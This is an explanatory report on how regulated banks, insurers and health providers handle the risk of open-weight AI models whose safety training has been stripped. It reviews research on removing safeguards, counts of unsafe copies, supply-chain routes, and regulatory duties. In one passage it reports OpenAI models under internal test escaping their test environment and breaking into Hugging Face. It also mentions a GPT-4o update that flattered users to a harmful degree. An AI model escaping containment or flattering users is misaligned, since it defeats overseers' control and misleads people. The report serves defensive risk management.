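# How regulated organisations manage the risk of AI model copies with their safety measures removed

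## What an unsafe copy is and how it can reach a regulated organisation

An unsafe copy of an AI model is a copy or derivative whose safety training someone has removed or seriously weakened. Safety training is the part of training that makes a model refuse or redirect harmful requests. Thousands of unsafe copies are openly available on the internet. Many derive from widely used model families that a bank, insurer or health provider may also use to draft letters, summarise records or answer customers. A deployer is an organisation that uses AI in its own work, as distinct from the company that develops or supplies the model. A regulated deployer answers to a supervisor for how its systems behave, so it needs to assess one exact version of a model and accept it for a stated use. That version is its approved model. Managing the risk of unsafe copies means making sure that the organisation is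 running its approved model, and limiting the damage if it is not or if an outsider uses an unsafe copy to attack the organisation.

### Weights, safety training and external safeguards

A language model produces text by putting its input through a long series of calculations. These calculations use numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and change it.

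Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights of their closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, on servers they control and offer a hosted service, which customers use by sending requests over the internet. A hosted service can also run on an open-weight model. A software supplier can download one, adapt it and sell access to it, and a hospital that buys the service may not know which model it uses or what the supplier has done to it.

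Safety training changes a model's weights. External safeguards are controls outside the weights, such as a filter on the model's output, a limit on who may use it or a rule that a person must approve its actions. Suppose a bank runs a chatbot whose safety training makes it refuse to write fraudulent emails, with a filter that blocks account numbers in its replies. If someone alters the weights, the chatbot may stop refusing, but the filter will still work. If someone downloads the same model at home, they get it without the bank's filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can publish filters alongside an open-weight model, but anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off. External safeguards therefore protect a deployer only on systems controlled by the deployer or a supplier it can trust.

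An unsafe copy also differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get an unaltered model to do what it would normally refuse. A provider can often patch a jailbreak, but the change in an unsafe copy is permanent, and the user needs no special wording to get around refusals.

### How easily safety training comes off

Safety training mostly changes what a model is willing to answer, and has much less effect on what it is able to answer. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, measured willingness and ability separately. They used several methods to remove the safety training from open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights, and compared each model before and after.

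They measured willingness by asking openly dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biological requests, but with as many as 95% after their safety training was removed. They measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test on the same fields, using questions innocuous enough that models rarely refuse them. Scores on the biology part ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safety training barely changed them.

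The researchers then multiplied compliance by accuracy to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. A model that answers 80% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 4% of dangerous requests scores about 0.03. If its compliance rises to 90%, the score rises to 0.72, even though its accuracy is unchanged. Larger models are more accurate, so the gap in scores between the original and altered versions widens with size.

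The 95% figure is a maximum, the results cover only two model families, and one of the Llama models complied fairly often even before it was altered. Removing the safety measures can also make a model's answers worse. After the researchers altered models by further training, an automated judge rated their answers to trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse. A second method, which needs no training, left answer quality almost unchanged.

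Choosing a sturdier model may not avoid the problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of alteration, trying 40 settings for each pairing. It counted an alteration only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, to avoid mistaking a broken model for a dangerous one. An automated grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. Under the most damaging alteration, every model scored above 0.74.

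Five of the 21 were variants that other researchers had trained to resist this treatment. One of the five lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the general test had already dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering, which would make it a poor choice for most work. The University of Waterloo's press release for the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, slightly oversells the sample. The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights each and included several versions of the same model. Still, early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so there is no sign that larger models are better protected.

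Removing safety measures has also become quick. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free tool to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reprinted in The Irish Times, 2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. This was a demonstration on one model and gives no rates, but it shows how little skill removal now takes.

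The testers in these three tests had made the copies themselves. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models that strangers had put online, giving them 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% on average, against 19.2% for five unmodified models. So the copies in circulation mostly work as advertised, though a fifth of the requests still ended in a refusal or in nonsense. Sokhansanj published a two-page correction in January 2026, so the article's exact figures are best read alongside it.

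An altered model can be hard for a deployer to spot. It may summarise an insurance claim as well as the original does. The difference shows when someone makes a harmful request, which may be rare in ordinary office use.

### How many unsafe copies there are, and why deletion does not recall them

The most detailed census is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), which covers Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original unsafe models, meaning models whose makers had removed the safety measures themselves. It also counted 8,164 repackaged copies, which are unsafe models that someone had compressed or converted, usually to run on an ordinary computer. That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, but the number varies widely. One producer's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies, more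 than nine each.

Production has also sped up. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, when an automated tool for removing safety measures came into use, and about 338 a month afterwards.

Other published counts differ from these because they cover different things. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal use by Lin and colleagues, reports about 11,000.

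| Source | Count | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Hugging Face pages found by keyword and by following known producers, then sorted by an AI model | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Hugging Face pages matching a broad list of keywords, with originals and repackaged copies together | Up to September 2025 |
| NPR | Over 6,000 | Models on Hugging Face made by one removal method | May 2026 |
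| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | About 11,000 | Models that a machine-learning system identified from a small starting set | 2025 |
| The Irish Times | More than 3,500 | Models made with one tool, by its author's own count | May 2026 |

Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay" and "freed", so the count probably included some models that never lost their safety training. 10a Labs used a narrower definition, but had an AI model do the sorting and did not check its decisions against human judgement. It also counted pages on the site, and two pages can hold the same weights. The order of magnitude is still reliable enough, with thousands of originals and more copies than originals.

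None of the counts measures how much people use the unsafe copies. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the models in his set, but one person may download a file many times, and a single popular unmodified model had 38.4 million downloads. Hugging Face held more than two million models at the time, so unsafe copies made up less than 0.5% of the models on the site.

Deleting the source does little about copies that people already have. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users to a harmful degree, it went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds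 of altered versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release.

Repackaging makes recall even harder because it puts the same model under other accounts, in other file formats and on other sites. One account that had published 936 repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. The company writes that those copies still exist elsewhere, though it inferred this from how the trade is organised and did not trace the files. The inference is reasonable, because deleting a web page does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. A crackdown could still make unsafe copies harder for newcomers to find, because three accounts published 52% of all the repackaged copies. But a compliance officer should plan as if any unsafe copy is permanent once published.

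### Stolen weights of closed models

Outsiders can't easily strip the safety training from a closed model because they would first have to steal its weights. In 2024 the research organisation RAND examined what it would take to protect weights from a range of attackers, and argued that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require investment to begin immediately.

Two incidents in 2026 came close to this and are easily confused with it. In one, a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected companies. According to *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, a second-hand account that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, they guessed the model's online location and used access that one of them had through contract work. The article describes this as short of wholesale theft. Someone who can only send requests to a hosted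 model cannot change its weights, and loses the use of it when the provider cuts off access.

In the other incident, the models carried out the attack, and nobody took their weights. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*).

Neither account reports a confirmed theft of a closed model's weights, but one could still have happened by December 2026, since a victim might not know of it or disclose it. A stolen model would matter mainly because it would be more capable than the unsafe copies now in circulation, but that advantage might not last. Perrigo puts open models three to six months behind the best closed ones, while the Financial Times article gives six to twelve months for open models to narrow the gap.

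### Four routes to harm

None of these copies changes the approved model. If a stranger strips the safety training from a copy of Llama, the file on an insurer's server stays the same and behaves as it did before. The number of unsafe copies in existence therefore doesn't show whether a particular organisation is exposed to them. The law firm Akerman conflated the existence of unsafe copies with exposure to them in a client alert of May 2026, when it warned that organisations running open-weight models "now face a demonstrated, low-skill attack surface". Altering a model does take little skill, but getting the altered model into an insurer's systems is a separate task and may be much harder.

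An unsafe copy can harm a regulated organisation in four ways. Someone may install an altered file, believing it is the approved model. A supplier may serve an altered model. Staff may alter the approved model themselves or run an unsafe copy. Outsiders may also use an unsafe copy against the organisation.

A technician could install an unsafe copy by mistake. Someone who wants a model to run on modest hardware will look for a compressed version, which a third party has often made. Some of the accounts that repackage unsafe copies also convert ordinary models in bulk. 10a Labs describes one with more than 26,000 models, among which the unsafe ones were incidental. An attacker might also pass off an altered file as the original. Nobody knows how common that is, because most of the counts above rely on the words that makers use to advertise their unsafe models, and a disguised file wouldn't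 include them. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models tend to pass through many parties, often in several countries, and that any of them can introduce harmful behaviour.

An unsafe copy could also reach an organisation through a breach of the site that hosts the model. In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, where many deployers get their models, and reached internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), issued within days, reported no evidence of tampering with public models. An altered model may behave normally in daily use, so organisations need to check the file itself to detect one.

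A deployer that uses a hosted service never sees the model file. The supplier could serve a different or altered model under the name of the one the deployer bought, which is called model substitution. It might do this to save money or through a configuration error. A supplier might also not realise that its model is unsafe. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a well-meaning developer who adapts an open-weight model to a new task, weakens its safety training without noticing, and then offers the result to others as a service.

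There is little evidence on how often suppliers serve unsafe copies. 10a Labs found a commercial service that had commissioned an unsafe copy and was openly selling access to it in a catalogue of 144 models, including mainstream ones. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one openly unsafe model among 529 in a large marketplace for hosted models. Open sale seems to be rare, and neither finding is an example of a supplier secretly replacing a model with an unsafe copy.

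Inside the organisation, the most likely way to weaken an approved model may be to train it further on the organisation's own documents. Deployers often do this so that the model handles their work better. Hossain and colleagues found that such retraining can erode safety training even when the data are harmless. For one Llama model with 8 billion weights, retraining on harmless data led to an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for deliberate attacks. These scores come from the most damaging of the 40 settings the researchers tried, so a typical project would probably do less harm. But a health provider that retrains its approved model on discharge letters then has a different model, which the earlier assessment does not cover.

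Hosted models can also lose their safety measures, because some providers let customers retrain them through a controlled service. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which people weakened a model's safety measures this way, using training data that passed the provider's checks.

Staff may also run an unsafe copy themselves. More than half of the models in Sokhansanj's set came in a file format designed for consumer hardware, and a model that runs on a laptop leaves no record with any provider. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safety training have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching bad actors. A fraud team, for example, might want one to write realistic scam messages for a training exercise. Problems start when the copy stays on the machine after the exercise, or when somebody connects it to live systems.

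Some people set up models with few controls. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 computers worldwide running open models that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly half allowed the model to run code or operate other software. The survey covered open models in general, in homes as well as data centres, so it doesn't measure how common unsafe copies are in regulated firms, but it suggests how easily an employee's experiment could be exposed to the public.

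The hardest route for an organisation to close is the one that runs entirely outside it. A fraudster can use an unsafe copy to write messages that impersonate a bank, or to help produce malicious software. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers behind *TamperBench*, said in the University of Waterloo's release that a capable model without its guardrails "can be used at scale for harm". The copy need not derive from the bank's approved model, so switching models would not help, and a bank that uses no AI is just as exposed. The bank's choice of model matters only for attacks on that model itself. Dombrowski and colleagues note that some of the prompts that defeat safety training require access to the weights, and if the model is open-weight, an attacker can develop such prompts on the published original without needing an unsafe copy.

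## What regulators expect of banks, insurers and health providers

The main US and EU rules for banks, insurers and health providers do not plainly require an organisation to prove that the model it is using is the one it assessed, though some come close. EU financial firms must test and approve changes to their software, US banks must consider controls on changes to systems that hold customer information, and makers of medical devices may need clearance before they change a model. An organisation that does not know which model it is using would struggle to meet these duties, but the rules mostly let it choose how to keep track.

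The rules also differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations are binding, and a regulator can penalise a breach. Supervisory guidance describes what a regulator considers good practice, and departing from it does not in itself break the law. Voluntary frameworks do not bind an organisation unless it agrees to them in a contract. Guidance and voluntary frameworks contain most of the text that deals directly with AI model versions and provenance, meaning the documented origin of a model and every change made to it since.

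### US banks and the 2026 model risk guidance

Banks have long used statistical models to price loans, estimate losses and flag suspicious payments. Model risk is the risk of harm from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

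SR 26-2 applies the same principles to models bought from vendors as to models built in-house, even though a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret. Sound practice includes validating the vendor's model, which means checking that it performs as expected and learning its limits. The bank should also monitor the model's results over time, and document and justify any adjustments it makes to suit its own business. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes these expectations as streamlined compared with those of 2011.

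A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI on the ground that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI can take actions, such as starting a payment, as well as produce text. Because the models that have safety training are generative, SR 26-2 leaves out the chatbots and drafting tools that could turn out to be unsafe copies, though it still covers conventional credit-scoring models. The footnote leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for the excluded tools from its own risk management and governance practices.

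Even if SR 26-2 covered generative AI, a bank could follow its vendor section and still miss a copy with its safety measures removed. Validation shows how a model performed when the bank tested it, and monitoring shows whether its results have worsened since. Neither would necessarily reveal an unsafe copy that does ordinary work as well as the original.

The guidance is also not binding. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Another footnote says they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. "Unsafe or unsound practice" is federal banking law's term for conduct the agencies can order a bank to stop. Suppose a bank let an AI agent make payments, had no record of which model the agent used, and lost money when the model followed a fraudster's instructions.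 SR 26-2 would not apply to the agent, but an examiner could still treat the missing controls as an unsafe practice, depending on the facts. Neither footnote mentions model identity.

More guidance may follow. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, states that the agencies plan to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request gathers comments and imposes no duties. It was still only planned on 9 July 2026, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it does not seem to have been issued since.

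### Third-party and security duties for US banks

A bank that buys access to a hosted model also has to manage its supplier. The agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party risk applies to any technology, including generative AI. The agencies expect a bank to keep an inventory of all its third-party relationships and to oversee most closely those that support critical activities. The guidance lists factors to consider when negotiating a contract and monitoring a supplier.

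In September 2026 the agencies, joined by the regulator of credit unions, proposed a shorter replacement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal drops those lists and lets banks leave low-risk suppliers out of a detailed inventory. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its risks. The bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities.

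The proposal would define a higher-risk relationship as one whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial breach of law or material harm to the bank's finances. That definition fits an outage better than a case where the supplier substitutes one model for another and the service keeps running. A bank that ranked its AI suppliers only by the harm an outage would cause could rate a drafting tool as low risk and never check which model the supplier was running.

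The proposed guidance is not yet final, and neither it nor the 2023 guidance it would replace is binding. The agencies have extended the comment period from 16 November to 16 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026), and they plan to withdraw the 2023 guidance only when they finalise the new version.

The firmer duties are older and come from standards for protecting customer information that the banking agencies set under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Each bank must have a written security programme, choose its service providers with care and require them by contract to protect the information. It must also consider a list of measures and adopt those that suit it. One of these is a procedure for keeping changes to customer information systems consistent with the programme. Replacing the weights of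 a model that reads customer records is arguably such a change. The standards do not mention AI, and a bank can decide that a measure does not suit it, so they support checking a model's identity but do not clearly require it.

### What examiners may ask

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that banking regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. They did so without waiting for new rules.

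In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing generative and agentic AI. The bulletin announcing it, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), takes its title from the US administration's current term for all AI. The framework has sixteen components, including third-party risk, cybersecurity, testing and internal audit. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow, so a simple program that can start transactions may need more control than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

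Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises parts of the framework that come close to addressing model identity. A bank may document a system's purpose before deployment and again after a material change, and its inventory may link that record to the system's provenance. Its cybersecurity controls may cover the model's integrity, and it may adapt its validation when it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. An examiner who followed these points could reasonably ask where a model came from and whether it had changed since approval.

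Nearly every point in the framework is something a bank "may" do. The OCC states that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they need not use it to assess themselves. A bank would not breach the framework by failing to answer an examiner's question about provenance, but that failure might count against it if something went wrong.

State regulators have taken a similar step. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many smaller banks may face these questions first. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general urged Congress in September 2026 to adopt firmer rules, after federal agencies had spent the year excluding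 agentic AI from their guidance.

### Voluntary frameworks for financial firms

Two voluntary frameworks go into more detail than the federal guidance. The US Treasury released one of them, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, in February 2026. A partnership of government and industry bodies developed it, drawing on a general AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the law firm Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. A firm fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, and its answers determine which of 230 control objectives apply. A firm with one pilot project therefore has fewer to meet than a firm that uses AI throughout its business.

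According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the other parts are a guidebook and a reference guide of more than 400 pages with examples of evidence for auditors. The controls on suppliers cover transparency, document exchange, audit rights and the incidents that should trigger action. Other controls cover model testing and access logging. Together they would give a firm much of the evidence it needs to trace a model, but a firm could have all these records without having compared the model in use with the approved one.

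Lowenstein Sandler, which advises on such matters, predicts that examiners will come to structure their questions around the framework and will want system logs as evidence where firms now offer written policies. The OCC later said that its own framework sets no enforceable standards, which is evidence against this prediction, at least for national banks. The framework is still useful for organising evidence that a firm may need anyway.

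The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) is an industry group whose members maintain a catalogue of AI risks and controls. Version 3 of its *AI Governance Framework* (2026), published in October, addresses changes to a model more directly than any of the US guidance. It describes how a provider may retrain a model, alter its hidden instructions or change how it runs the model, for example by compressing the weights (quantisation), without telling customers. The bank's test results then apply to a version it no longer uses. FINOS says this can cause problems in audits, because the bank may be unable to explain or reproduce a past decision.

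FINOS's main remedy for versioning risk is version pinning, in which the customer asks for one fixed version of a hosted model, called a snapshot. FINOS warns that pinning does not make a model's answers identical each time, because language models normally include some randomness. A bank therefore can't treat one unexpected answer as proof that the model has changed. Pinning also relies on the provider to serve the version it names. The FINOS catalogue lists tampering with a foundation model as a separate risk from versioning. The two risks call for different evidence, because a provider's change notice can reveal a routine update but not tampering.

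### EU duties for deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts binding duties on deployers, mainly those that use high-risk systems. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, emergency triage systems, and many AI medical devices. A tool that only helps staff draft letters would normally not count as high-risk, even if someone had removed its safety training.

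Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to take suitable technical and organisational measures to use it according to the provider's instructions. The deployer must also monitor how the system operates, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A bank or insurer can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to it under EU financial law.

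Article 26 has some bearing on model identity because it requires organisations to follow the provider's instructions. Those instructions and the provider's technical documents describe a particular system, and the technical documents must state its version. A hospital that ran an unsafe copy inside a triage system would probably not be using the system as instructed. But Article 26 does not require the hospital to compare the installed model with the version in the documents, and a hospital with no reason to suspect a change could follow the instructions in good faith.

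The Act places the more technical duties on the provider. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must include measures against tampering with training data or ready-made components. A deployer that buys a high-risk system can therefore ask the provider how it protects the model, but one that builds its own high-risk system on an open-weight model becomes the provider and must meet these duties itself.

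### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can also become a provider by changing a system. Under Article 25, this happens in three cases:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

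A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The definition depends on the effect of a change, whatever the intent. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless retraining can erode safety training. A bank might buy a credit assessment system built on a language model and retrain the model on its own loan files. If the original provider had not planned for the retraining, and it weakened the system's accuracy or security, the bank could become the provider and would then need its own technical documents, risk management system and conformity assessment. The same reasoning probably applies if an employee replaces the model with an unsafe copy,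 although the Act does not discuss that case.

Article 25 therefore gives deployers a strong reason to control changes, since an unrecorded change could give them duties they are not prepared for. It does less about changes a supplier makes. If the supplier of a high-risk system secretly replaces the model, it normally remains responsible as provider, and the deployer may never learn of the change.

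### The compute threshold and the removal of safety training

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers must document how they trained and tested these models and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from most of this documentation unless the models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

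The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is indicative, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

Removing safety training falls far below this threshold. The version of Llama 3.3 that Meta released has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per weight per token:

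6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

A third of that is about 2.1 × 10²⁴. Even if the hardware in the Financial Times's ten-minute test could perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the speed of a powerful data-centre chip, ten minutes would amount to 6 × 10¹⁷ calculations. The threshold is about 3.5 million times higher.

Slower methods would also fall below the threshold. Retraining the whole model would reach it only with about 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount, and a company's own documents would rarely come near that. If the computing power used to train the original model cannot be found out, the guidelines use a fixed figure, which for most models is a third of 10²³ calculations. The ten-minute removal still uses about 55,000 times less computing power than that. Some methods need no training, so it is unclear whether they use any training compute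 as the guidelines mean the term.

Someone who publishes an unsafe copy will therefore usually not count as the provider of a new general-purpose model, and will not have to supply the documents required of providers. A deployer can't rely on EU paperwork to find out that a downloaded model has been altered. The threshold is based on the effort behind a change, and removing safety training takes little effort but changes a model's behaviour a lot. The threshold makes more sense for its original purpose, which was to spare thousands of small developers from duties meant for the companies that train large models.

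Article 25 has no compute test, so it can apply to a modification below the threshold. A bank that alters the model inside its credit assessment system could become the provider of that high-risk system, even if it does not become the provider of the general-purpose model.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

The rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them started a year later. The dates for high-risk systems are less settled. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit assessment and life insurance pricing, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A deployer should check which date applies to it in the current consolidated text of the Act, since many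 published summaries give only the original dates.

### DORA and the suppliers of EU financial firms

EU banks and insurers also have duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), whether or not a system is high-risk. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers the security of the technology that financial firms use. It comes closer than any other binding law to requiring a check on model identity, though it does not mention unsafe copies.

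DORA requires a firm to identify and document its technology assets. The firm must also have controls to ensure that it records, tests, assesses, approves, implements and verifies system changes in a controlled way. Detailed rules under DORA also require measures against accidental alteration or deliberate manipulation of systems during development, maintenance and deployment. A model file is part of a software system, so an insurer that installs a new one should be able to show who approved it and that the installed file is the approved one. This is an interpretation, because the rules do not mention weights, and a supervisor might accept weaker evidence.

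The supplier rules cover ongoing technology services, which would normally include a hosted model. A firm that uses a supplier remains fully responsible for complying with the law. It must check suppliers before signing, keep a register of its contracts and include certain terms in them. For services that support critical or important functions, the terms must include rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must also report developments that might materially affect its ability to provide the agreed service. A change of model would clearly fall under that duty only if the agreed service specified the model.

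The supplier rules are of little use when a firm downloads an open-weight model for free. No supplier provides a continuing service, so the firm has no one to audit and no contract to enforce. The rules on assets and changes still apply, and they make the firm responsible for checking the file.

### Insurers

US states regulate insurance. Their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. The bulletin takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it, and roughly half the states had done so by 2025.

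The bulletin states that existing laws, such as those against unfair discrimination, apply to decisions insurers make with AI. Unlike SR 26-2, it covers generative AI. Each insurer should keep a written programme for governing AI systems throughout their life. Insurers should also investigate suppliers before using their data or models and, where appropriate, obtain contract terms that give them audit rights and require suppliers to cooperate with regulators. A regulator can ask for an insurer's inventory of models and for evidence of validation and testing. These records would identify the model the insurer had approved but might not show whether it was running that model.

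Many states have also enacted the NAIC's model law on data security. Insurers in those states must assess the risks to their information systems, oversee their service providers and, where appropriate, test the security of applications that others have developed. An insurer could reasonably treat a downloaded AI model as such an application.

An NAIC group is also working on the oversight of third-party data and models. In late 2025 it circulated a proposal for suppliers to register with state regulators. This would help regulators identify a model's supplier and get answers from it. Registration alone would not show whether the supplier was giving an insurer the same version from month to month, and it would do little about open-weight models whose makers have no dealings with the insurer.

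The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published its *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* in August 2025. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and explains how existing EU insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. It therefore covers many uses that Article 26 of the Act leaves out, such as claims handling and customer service. EIOPA expects insurers to take measures in proportion to the risk, including human oversight, cybersecurity and records that let others trace and reproduce a model's results. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy. The opinion creates no new legal duties, but an insurer that can't identify the model behind a past decision will find it hard to show that the decision was reproducible.

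### Health providers

In the United States, the main security duty comes from the Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which binds most health providers and suppliers that handle patient information for them. A provider must analyse the risks to electronic patient information, record activity in systems that contain it and have suitable contracts with those suppliers. It must also re-evaluate its security when its operations or environment change.

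The HIPAA Security Rule protects patient data, so it applies to an AI model only when the model handles such data. Its integrity standard, for example, requires organisations to protect patient information from improper alteration, but does not mention the software that reads it. A clinic that replaced the model summarising its patient records would have good reason to repeat its risk analysis. The rule would do little to restrict the clinic's choice of model for a chatbot that only answered questions about parking. In January 2025 the US health department proposed to strengthen the rule, partly by requiring a written inventory of technology assets, which could include AI software.

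The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ties its approval more closely to a particular version, but it places duties mainly on manufacturers. A manufacturer that changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs to make a new submission to the FDA. If it expects to update an AI model, it can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what their effects may be. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

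A manufacturer that replaced the model in a diagnostic device with an altered copy would probably need to make a new submission to the FDA, unless an authorised plan covered the change. A hospital that uses the device benefits from this control but has no matching duty to check the model. If the hospital alters the device in a way that significantly changes its performance or purpose, it risks being treated as a manufacturer. Many of the language models in hospitals are not regulated by the FDA because they do administrative work, such as drafting letters or summarising meetings.

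In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance has seven elements, including governance, data security, continuing quality monitoring and the voluntary reporting of safety events. Monitoring a tool after its introduction would help health organisations notice a model that had begun to perform worse, but it can miss an unsafe copy in a hospital just as it can in a bank.

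### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles for banks have been in force since May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Unlike SR 26-2, they do not exclude generative AI. The regulator expects these banks to keep a full inventory of models and to apply the principles to models from vendors. These supervisory expectations carry more weight than the US guidance because the regulator has not ruled out criticising banks that depart from them.

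The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. The draft covers all financial institutions, including insurers, and applies to generative AI and AI agents. It calls for an inventory of AI uses, controls throughout a system's life and attention to third-party AI. Singapore's guidelines are not law, but the regulator can take poor compliance into account when it assesses a firm's risk. Both approaches give supervisors a clearer basis than SR 26-2 for asking which generative model a firm uses, but neither prescribes how to prove which model it is.

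### How the rules compare

| Rule or framework | Main duty | Binding force | Treatment of model identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, US banks | Validate and monitor models, including those from vendors | Non-binding; law on unsafe practices still applies | None for generative AI, which is out of scope |
| Third-party guidance of 2023, US banks | Assess and monitor suppliers | Non-binding; replacement proposed | Indirect, through supplier oversight |
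| Customer information standards, US banks | Protect customer information and oversee service providers | Binding, with some choice of measures | Indirect, through control of system changes |
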